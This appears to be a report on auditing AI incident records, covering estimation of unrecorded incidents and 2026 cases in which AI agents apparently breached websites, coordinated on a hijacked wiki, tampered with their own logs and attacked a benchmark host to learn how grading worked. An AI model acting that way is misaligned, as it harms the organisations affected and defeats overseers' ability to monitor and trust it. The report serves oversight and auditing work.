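Two lists can be dependent even if neither party copies the other, because some incidents are easier to notice. Suppose there are 20 conspicuous incidents and 100 subtle ones, and two parties working separately each find 60 per cent of the conspicuous ones and 5 per cent of the subtle ones. On average, each list has 17 incidents and the lists share between seven and eight, nearly all conspicuous. The formula gives an estimate of about 39 incidents, less than a third of the true 120.

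An auditor with only two lists cannot use them to test for dependence between them. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, explains that dependence arises there because the examining doctor has probably heard that a death was work-related if the police and the labour inspectorate know of it. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, which make it possible to model some dependence.

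Three sources help but do not solve the problem. Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease*, simulated 5,000 patients and three surveillance systems under eight sets of conditions. Each of the five methods they tried was biased under at least one set. Under the most complicated conditions, methods that accounted for earlier detections came within 20 to 30 per cent of the true total.

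Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on AI agents' actions in a setup that recorded the true number. Theodoro replayed agent sessions and temporarily shut down the components that delivered two of the logs, so both lost records at the same time. The 95 per cent interval estimated from those two logs contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. The estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions, out of more than 300. The intervals were typically only about four actions wide, which made the wrong estimates look precise.

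Theodoro then compared the logs with a third record, the final state of the system the agents had worked on, which the shutdowns did not affect. The interval now contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them all as failures would reduce the success rate from 97 to 90 per cent. The experiment used a single setup and counted actions rather than incidents, but it suggests that a second list is most useful if it is unaffected by whatever made the first one incomplete. Two lists that both depend on the company's monitoring may be little more useful than one.

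### Measured under-reporting in drug safety

Drug regulators have long relied on voluntary reports of side effects. To measure how many side effects go unreported, researchers search intensively for drug reactions among a group of patients, then check how many reached the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median rate of under-reporting was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the results lay between 82 and 98 per cent.

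If 94 per cent of cases go unreported, the true number is about 17 times the reported number. At 82 per cent it is between five and six times, and at 98 per cent it is 50 times. An auditor who used the median of 94 per cent to correct a count could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

People do not always report serious harm more reliably than minor harm. In five general-practice studies of adverse drug reactions, the median under-reporting rate was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median rate for serious reactions was 95 per cent.

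Other measurements of the share of cases reported vary just as much. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4 per cent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, reports were made for 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. For vaccines in the United States, *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) cites earlier estimates that the system captured 47 per cent of cases of a bowel disorder after rotavirus vaccination and 68 per cent of paralytic polio cases caused by the oral vaccine. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) compared American reports with the number expected from each drug's use. For statins, the share reported ranged from roughly 0.01 to 44 per cent.

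Publicity can change reporting quickly. After patients in New Zealand switched to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, reports of side effects to the national system averaged 6 a month before any media coverage and 79 a month during four months of television coverage, according to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*. Some of the extra symptoms may have been real, because people can feel ill when they expect to (the nocebo effect). Publicity can therefore raise the true incident rate as well as the chance of reporting, as it did when Grok picked up the "MechaHitler" joke.

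Official warnings can have the same effect on reporting. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown) more than doubled after a 2001 warning, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. New drugs also tend to receive more reports, according to *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*. If users watch a new model more closely in its first weeks, reports could rise after an update even if the model is no worse.

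Harm that resembles an existing problem can go unnoticed for years. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found that health records could have revealed the link between the painkiller rofecoxib and heart attacks by 2000 or 2001, about four years before voluntary reports did. Doctors may not suspect a drug when the patient's illness already makes a heart attack more likely. A chatbot that slightly worsened the condition of people already in distress could be missed for the same reason.

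These studies are good evidence that voluntary reports can miss most harm, and they give an auditor good reason to doubt that a record of AI incidents is complete. However, their percentages do not transfer to AI, so an auditor should not use the 94 per cent figure to correct a count of incidents. A doctor usually reports on someone else's product, while an AI developer often reports on its own, so it has more reason not to report problems. But a developer may also be able to search millions of stored conversations, and to search them again when it has a better detector. AI systems also change more often than drugs, so a reporting rate measured for an AI product one year may be out of date the next.

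### What data to request

To turn a count into a rate, the auditor needs records that only the company is likely to have.

| Request | Details to ask for |
|---|---|
| Usage | Daily sessions for each snapshot, access route and subscription plan, and how the company defines a session |
| Monitoring coverage | The share of sessions monitored on each route, which users or products are excluded, and the results of tests with planted cases |
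| Changes in monitoring | The dates of new detectors, alert thresholds, review procedures and definitions of an incident |
| Origin of each case | Who noticed it first, along with the dates needed to calculate the disclosure lag |

For agents, hours of work or number of actions may be a better measure of use than sessions, since one session can last a few seconds or a whole day. The auditor should choose the measure before calculating any rates, because the choice can determine whether the incident rate appears to rise or fall.

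If the company has changed its detector, the auditor can ask it to run the new one on stored sessions from before the change. In the invented example, the new detector should find about 15 incidents in the first 40 million sessions, where the old one found 12. That gives 0.375 incidents per million sessions, the same rate as after the update. If the company has deleted the old sessions, it can run both detectors on new sessions for a few weeks to see how much more the new one finds.

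If a company refuses to provide usage or monitoring data, the auditor can report how many incidents are on record and describe them, but cannot use the count to say whether the system became safer.

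## Checking whether an incident record is complete

Usage and monitoring data help an auditor interpret a company's incident count only if the company's list of incidents is reasonably complete. In September 2026 the public learned of incidents at a German wiki, at an Australian government website and at companies that Google's models had hacked. An auditor relying on what OpenAI and Google had published by August would have missed all three.

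An auditor can search for events that belong in an incident record but are missing, check the record itself for gaps, and work out how long each event took to be recorded. These checks can't prove that the record is complete, because there may always be an event that no one recorded.

### Records that other people hold

An AI system that acts outside its developer's computers usually leaves traces on other people's computers. The auditor collects these traces and checks whether each one has a matching entry in the developer's incident record.

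| Who holds the record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Website owners | Server logs and edit histories with exact times | A network address may identify only a cloud provider |
| Affected organisations | Notices from the developer, and their own investigations | They may never have noticed the event |
| Regulators | Reports the developer filed, and when they arrived | The reports are usually confidential |
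| Journalists and outside researchers | Events the developer has not published | Dates can be wrong, and several accounts may describe one event |
| The company's staff | Cases that colleagues discussed but left off the list | Each person may know only part of the story |

Searching the company's list by date and affected party is better than searching by name, since the company may use a different name for the event. The auditor should also allow a day or two on either side of the date for time zones.

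A matching entry for every trace of an incident found outside the company is encouraging but not conclusive, because outsiders mostly find conspicuous events. The company may also have added some entries only after reading about the events elsewhere, so the date it created each entry is as important as the entry itself.

### Gaps in numbers and dates

Suppose a company's incident list runs from number 101 to number 140 but has only 34 entries. The auditor should ask what happened to the other six. The company may have merged duplicates, restricted access to sensitive cases, or used the same numbering for unrelated tickets. The auditor can easily check each explanation in an export from the original ticketing system. Unbroken numbering is weak evidence that a list is complete if the company assigned the numbers while preparing the list for the audit.

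Gaps in the dates are harder to interpret. If a company records an average of two incidents a week and they happen independently, the chance of none in a given three-week period is e^(−6), or about 1 in 400. A gap like that needs an explanation, such as a pause in testing or a monitor that had stopped working.

The auditor also has to check which period a list covers. The six misalignment reports that OpenAI published on 16 September 2026 go back only six months, so the auditor cannot determine from them whether OpenAI observed any misalignment before mid-March.

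### Four dates for each event

For each event, the auditor should record when it occurred, when the company discovered it, when the company notified the people affected and any authorities, and when the public learned of it. Recording only the total time from occurrence to disclosure can obscure the reason for a delay. A long delay before discovery suggests weak monitoring, while a long delay after discovery means that someone decided to wait or that no one made a decision.

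| Event in 2026 | Occurrence | Discovery | Notification | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | 24 May to 22 June | Not stated, possibly by 21 June | European Commission, date undisclosed | 4 September |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Google's models at other companies | May | July | Unknown | Mid-September |

In each of these cases, someone other than the developer told the public first. Outside researchers and Reuters revealed the wiki episode, Australia's prime minister revealed the breach of the Medicare portal, and the Wall Street Journal revealed Google's incident.

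### How researchers reconstructed the wiki episode

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In spring 2026, thousands of AI agents began using it as an unauthorised message board while they worked on test tasks. A group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by agents.

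A moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, but the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them. SiliconANGLE reported that they found roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. The agents first managed to write to the site on 24 May, and the editing stopped on 22 June.

The edit history is a better source for these dates than the news coverage. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents used the wiki for roughly two months, but the dates above span only 30 days.

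The researchers had four reasons to attribute the activity to OpenAI:

- About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence, since anyone can choose a name.
- About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Azure has many other customers, so this only fails to rule OpenAI out.
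- The messages dealt with the kind of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models. That narrows the field to AI developers and people running similar tests.
- Visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco, browsing as a person would, first appeared on 21 June. The editing stopped the next day.

The visits are the strongest of the four because an outsider could not easily fake an address on OpenAI's network, and because the visits came just before the activity ended. They may also help show when OpenAI found out. The researchers took them as a sign that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down, but the test runs might have finished on their own.

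On 5 September, the day after the researchers published, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. It said it had treated the episode as misalignment research, not as a security incident, and was still notifying parties its models had affected less seriously. Nolan noted that OpenAI did not say what it had known about the wiki or when it had learned of it.

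### The reported resistance inside OpenAI

Two people familiar with the matter gave Reuters a later date for OpenAI's discovery than the site visits suggest. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, quotes them as saying that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks before 4 September and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Both accounts could be right, since an engineer might have stopped the agents in June without telling anyone senior until August. If the company first knew on 21 June, the public found out 75 days later.

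Four people also told the reporters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine a broader pattern of agent activity, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The company added that it had acted in good faith, and that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

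The denial is narrower than the allegation. It concerns the legal team, but the sources said others resisted too. It also refers to investigating the incident, while the reported dispute was about widening the inquiry. But the sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't see what the investigators proposed or how anyone answered. An auditor with access could request the proposals, the replies and the final scope of the inquiry. Some of the lawyers' messages may be legally privileged, and if the company withholds them, the auditor should record that.

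The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach could not fill this gap. OpenAI had limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to METR (2026), and the wiki activity had stopped four days before that period began.

### What other searchers found

Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described how volunteers began finding more sites within hours of the wiki report. By 10 September, six separate investigations had found more than ten, according to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026). Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI alone had identified 18 that the agents used between May and July. The investigators searched other sites for usernames and strings of data from the wiki. Matches like these are stronger evidence of a link than a shared cloud provider. Reuters considered the behaviour closer to spam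 than to hacking.

Some traces were in places few auditors would think to check. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and that a public web statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded tens of thousands of their requests. Slade Byrd told Nolan that the new findings pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report. The dates 24 May and 22 June therefore apply to one wiki and probably not to the whole episode.

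On 9 September OpenAI told Reuters that its review had not yet turned up anything else "matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". An auditor should notice that this wording does not rule out smaller incidents. OpenAI already knew of at least one, at an Australian government website.

Outside lists can also contain errors. The OECD's largely automated monitor produced at least three entries about the wiki within days. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the episode in spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023. The third, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines it with the Hugging Face breach. An auditor who matched these entries to OpenAI's list by date could have concluded that OpenAI had left out two earlier incidents that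 never happened. Duplicates and wrong dates would also distort any estimate based on the overlap between two lists.

### The Australian government website

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information.

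The delay that followed is unusually well documented because, at a senator's request, the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from them.

The widely quoted figure of 84 days for the delay in notifying Australia, which appears in the headline of Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), mixes two time zones. It counts from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of OpenAI's email. In Australian time, the breach happened at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June and the email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, so the delay was 83 days. The difference doesn't affect the criticism of OpenAI, but a one-day error could change whether a company is judged to have met a 72-hour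 deadline.

| Interval, in Australian time | Days |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record (by 12 August) | At most 54 |
| Internal record to email | At least 29 |
| Email to publication on 24 September | 14 |
| Breach to publication | 97 |

OpenAI's security team recorded the incident after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the company probably failed to detect it for about the first 54 days. For at least the next 29 days, the company knew about the incident but had not told the agency concerned.

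The email went to an address for public security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff found it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. An auditor who entered only "10 September" as the notification date would miss this second delay, so it makes sense to record when a notice was sent, when somebody read it, and when it reached people who could act on it.

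OpenAI had earlier chances to raise the matter in person. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and its head of global policy met senior officials on 14 September. Neither appears to have mentioned it, according to *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026).

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. If so, asking Services Australia for its incident records in August would not have revealed the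 breach.

### What OpenAI left out on 16 September

OpenAI's disclosures of 16 September did not mention the Australian breach, although the company had known about it for at least five weeks and had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Hashim points out that the framework published that day "favors disclosure even when significance is uncertain".

OpenAI had a defensible reason to wait, whether or not it was the actual one. Services Australia had confirmed the weakness only the day before, and describing it publicly before the agency fixed it could have helped an attacker. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. These concerns would justify leaving out the details, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the list was incomplete by adding a line saying it was holding back an incident at an affected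 organisation's site.

An entry's content can also be incomplete. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had created a small test file on the server. Two weeks later, Novaknown found that OpenAI's public account did not corroborate the prime minister's statement that the model had written files there. An auditor should ask for the private notices and compare them line by line with the public ones.

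The list of affected Australian sites also grew. According to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026), OpenAI apologised on 29 September and named four bodies, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and the Victorian health department. By the hearing a week later, the company had confirmed access to data in at least five federal and state websites. Kwon said the company had found no others in Australia but would adjust its approach if it did.

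OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of cybersecurity incidents involving misaligned agents. Its review covered around 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. An outside auditor is unlikely to repeat a search of that size, but can ask which logs it covered, which logs the company had already deleted, and how well the search found cases known beforehand.

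The same questions apply to a company that reports finding nothing. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the inquiry that the company had found no unauthorised interaction with Australian government systems, "and we have looked". His statement that Anthropic looked is more useful than a bare denial, but its value as evidence depends on where and how the company looked.

### Transluce's search of public scan records

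On 23 September, the day the prime minister spoke, the non-profit research lab Transluce published evidence that the activity had started months before the wiki episode. For *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security threats. They found tens of thousands of requests that AI agents had apparently made while looking for data, and released them so that others could check.

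The researchers graded their evidence, which makes the report easier to use in an audit:

| Finding | How firmly the researchers state it |
|---|---|
| Agents used the service from 6 March 2026 | They "find evidence" of this, about two months before the activity reported earlier |
| Similar activity continued until 16 September | They say it suggests that agents may still have been active |
| Agents tried to hack three public data providers in May and June | They saw no sign of success but could not rule it out, because some scans are private |
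| Two of the three attempts came from the agents behind the wiki activity | They link them through shared targets, tactics and timing |
| Agents used the service in November 2025 | They call this evidence weaker and are less sure the same agents were involved |

The link to OpenAI is strongest for the two attempts in the fourth row, because OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Much of the scan traffic also collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. The evidence that OpenAI was responsible for the March and September activity is less direct.

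Transluce connected the two attempts to the agents on the wiki, which the researchers who studied the wiki believed were a separate group from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, wrote instead that Transluce had connected the attempts to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI did not immediately answer Fortune's questions about the report. Its apology of 29 September amounts to a partial reply, because the bodies it named included the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, one of the three targets Transluce identified. But the dates don't quite match. In the timeline from the tabled documents, the agent tried the institute's data before it turned to the Medicare portal on 19 June, while Transluce dates the agent's attempt on the institute to 20 and 21 June. These could be two separate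 attempts, so an auditor should not treat them as one without seeing OpenAI's logs.

In the SBS News and Information Age reports, neither the apology nor Kwon's evidence addressed the activity in March or mid-September. The September activity is more serious for an auditor because it came after 18 August, when OpenAI announced stricter controls on its unreleased models. If the September agents were also OpenAI's, those controls had not fully worked.

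Two further searches extended the record. On 30 September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) added a Portuguese web archive to their sources and reported, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, failed hacking attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national library and archives. They found no case of agents obtaining non-public information. On 28 September, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security listed 55 websites from which it said OpenAI's agents had taken data between March and 20 September. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that most of the data was public. The firm also found signs that the agents had tried to erase records of their actions, so even a careful outside search may miss some events.

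An auditor could ask OpenAI which of the 55 sites belong to the 100 or more organisations it notified. A site missing from OpenAI's list isn't necessarily an omission, because collecting public data may not count as a cybersecurity incident, or the agent may not have been OpenAI's. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a case from October in which three other developers' models, including Grok 4.5, tried to get around website restrictions during public benchmark runs, and another in which the model and its operator are unknown. By October, such behaviour was no longer good evidence that OpenAI had built the agent.

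### Google's incident of May 2026

Far less is known about Google's case. In May 2026 its models hacked other companies. According to Hashim, Google discovered this in July but did not disclose it until the Wall Street Journal reported it in September.

The account gives only months for the first two dates, so the auditor can calculate only ranges for the delays. Google took between 31 and 91 days to discover the incident. Hashim wrote on 24 September that the newspaper's report had appeared the previous week, which would be between 14 and 20 September, so the public learned of the incident between 45 and 81 days after Google discovered it. Even the shortest possible delay after discovery is longer than the 29 days that OpenAI is known to have waited before it emailed Services Australia, though the comparison is unfair to Google in one respect because it compares publication with notification.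 Hashim does not say when Google told the affected companies, so an auditor would have to ask Google for that date.

### Three explanations for a missing entry

An incident can be missing from a company's record because the company did not know about it, knew about it but did not classify it as an incident, or deliberately withheld it. In the first case the company needs better monitoring, and in the second it needs a better definition of an incident. If the company withheld the incident, the auditor has to treat the rest of the record with more suspicion.

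| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not know | The first internal mention comes from a later search of old logs | Staff had visited the affected site or stopped the agents |
| It knew but did not classify the event as an incident | A written decision from the time, consistent with how it treated similar events | The reason appears only after the event becomes public |
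| It knew and withheld the event | A draft notice, a confidential report to a regulator, or an instruction to wait | Nobody with authority to disclose it had heard of it |

More than one explanation can apply to the same event at different times. In the Australian case, the tabled documents support the first explanation until some time before 12 August. After that, OpenAI knew and held the information back, which Kwon said it did to establish the facts. The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI intended to conceal the breach permanently, and OpenAI eventually reported it when the agency might never have found it itself.

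For the wiki, OpenAI offers the second explanation, and its published research on misalignment gives this some support. The first is hard to maintain for the weeks before publication, given the visits from OpenAI's network and the accounts of its staff. Whether the third also applies may depend on when OpenAI reported the incident to the European Commission. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before the researchers published, OpenAI had considered the episode serious enough to report to a regulator but had told the public nothing. A later report may just have been a response to the publicity. An auditor with access could establish the date by asking OpenAI for its dated copy of the report.

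After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress also sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it knew of similar cases. According to Representative Pat Ryan, the company refused to answer. A refusal is weak evidence of concealment, because companies often decline such questions on legal advice. But from the date of the letter, somebody at OpenAI had reason to search for other cases, and the auditor can ask what they found.

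Google's discovery in July rules out the first explanation for the weeks that followed. Nothing in Hashim's account helps decide between the other two, and the obvious first step would be to check how Google classified the event internally.

The activity that Transluce dated to March is the least settled of these cases. OpenAI may have missed it, may have found it and classified it as research, or may have had nothing to do with it. An auditor could give OpenAI a sample of the requests and ask for every internal record about them, with its creation date. A record from before 23 September would show that OpenAI already knew about the activity, while only later records would suggest that it learned of it from Transluce. If OpenAI had no record, the auditor would need to find out whether it still had the logs from March before accepting that the agents belonged to someone else.

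## Working with records that the company selects

Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident from the traces it leaves on other people's computers, but to learn what happened inside a company, an auditor mostly has to rely on the records the company chooses to hand over. Even if every record is genuine, the collection can mislead if the company leaves out other relevant records.

| The company's choice | How accurate records can still mislead |
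|---|---|
| Dates in scope | The warning signs came before the first date |
| Systems covered | The documents describe the public model, while staff use a more capable one |
| Transcripts supplied | A keyword search finds only the kinds of case that somebody thought to search for |
| Redactions | Readers see a monitor's successes but not its failures |
| Permission to publish | Readers see only the reviews that the company allowed |
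| Payment | A reviewer who hopes for more work softens the wording |

A company can also select records by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in July and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The AI agents it used to find the relevant transcripts had missed a set containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. If METR had received only the first collection, it would have counted three incidents instead of four, even though the records were genuine.

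### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour, and the two organisations published their report on 26 August.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms they worked under in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, and they spent six days there in total. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a much larger set of transcripts.

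OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope.

In practice the period was shorter, because OpenAI had rebuilt the affected system in early July and erased the messages on it. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the rebuild, so nearly all their findings come from the seven days from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the work gives these seven days as the period OpenAI had defined, so an auditor citing the scope should take it from the full report.

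The agreement covered seven questions about the agents. It left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how well the safeguards worked, and OpenAI's investigation and repairs. The investigators also could not examine whether the breach was part of a broader pattern.

OpenAI had asked for one of the seven questions, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The question was sensible, and the investigators found that the test had contributed, because many of the tasks were impossible and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. But the safeguards were out of scope, so the investigators could not assess how much their absence had contributed to the breach. A reader could therefore come away with a lopsided explanation even though every statement in it was correct.

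METR took no fee, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. Credits are less tempting than a fee because nobody can keep them. They still made the depth of the work depend on OpenAI, which also controlled how fast the investigators could run the model they used for analysis.

A reviewer may care more about future access than about money. Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They admit that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but a reader can't tell which passages would have been blunter without that worry.

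OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased others and put each paraphrase in curly brackets to show that the wording is not the agent's own. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

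### How much of the activity the records covered

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set like this is useful for studying how agents attacked, but not for estimating what share of agents joined in, because the search favoured those that had. On the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together held about 1,300 transcripts.

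To check coverage, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. But most of the transcripts had small gaps and some ended early, so the collection recorded only a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

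This is a good check, and any auditor with two linked sets of records can copy it. But a sample of 100 is fairly small. If the investigators had traced 92 of the 100 messages, for instance, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 85 to 96 per cent. The sample also came from the main board, so it did not cover what agents said elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages on the system. The investigators thought this plausible but did not check it carefully, and they knew that some agents had exchanged files on outside services.

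The agents may also have altered the records. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to change or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that any had succeeded and thought it unlikely, but they had no transcripts from the days when tampering would have been easiest.

Agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests. One would partly expect this even if agents had also made more skilful falsifications, because those would be harder to find. The investigators reply that they would also have expected some cases of middling skill if agents had managed anything ambitious, and they found none.

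The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had run roughly 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The reviewing agents produced more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make deceptive behaviour look more innocent. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying to them but could not rule it out.

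The findings do not all depend on these weak points to the same degree:

| Finding | How well it survives |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Well. AI classifiers did some of the counting, but missing records would tend to raise the numbers |
| Some agents falsified parts of their own logs | Very well, since a few clear cases are enough |
| The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored | Fairly well, though it relies on AI summaries of their reasoning |
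| No agent falsified its log on a larger scale | Poorly, because success could have removed the evidence |

### How OpenAI's own account differs

OpenAI published its account on the same day. The investigators had not seen it, but OpenAI had drawn on their work, so agreement between the two accounts is not fully independent evidence.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins on 12 May, more than six weeks before the first date the outsiders could examine. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with an outage in July did not know of the board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. For an auditor assessing how well OpenAI handles incidents, this is probably the most important fact in either account, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. But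 METR and Redwood had no mandate to find out who knew what in May, and CrowdStrike, the security firm that helped OpenAI check its understanding, was advising the company.

The two accounts also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring, since they already had a way to produce the answers. The accounts partly overlap, since OpenAI also describes agents that had the right answer and kept attacking over concerns about the grader. The difference still affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to fool the grader.

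OpenAI's monitoring was not running on these tests, but the company says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that, for its review of past activity, it improved its monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same incident it had used to improve it, and a good result would be weak evidence that the system would detect the next one. An auditor would want to see the system tested on an incident that nobody had used to improve it.

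Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page technical report did not include the prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions, which told agents to solve each task in one specified way. Forlini also found Hugging Face's own postmortem, published on 29 July, more technical than OpenAI's. Hugging Face's records are also valuable to an auditor because OpenAI did not choose them. Both those records and the transcripts show that the agents lost access on 13 July.

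### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In the Hugging Face case, the company chose the records and outsiders wrote the report. By contrast, Anthropic writes the argument in its risk reports itself, and outsiders review it. It published its second such report on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of it, the report is 186 pages long and raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

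Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it.

The withheld examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader with only the public version could have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic had also selected what went into the internal version, so METR could not know what it would have concluded from the underlying logs.

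METR nevertheless agreed, as its best guess, that the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and it gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is why METR could lose some confidence in the monitoring and keep the same conclusion. However, a more capable model would weaken the main reason for that conclusion.

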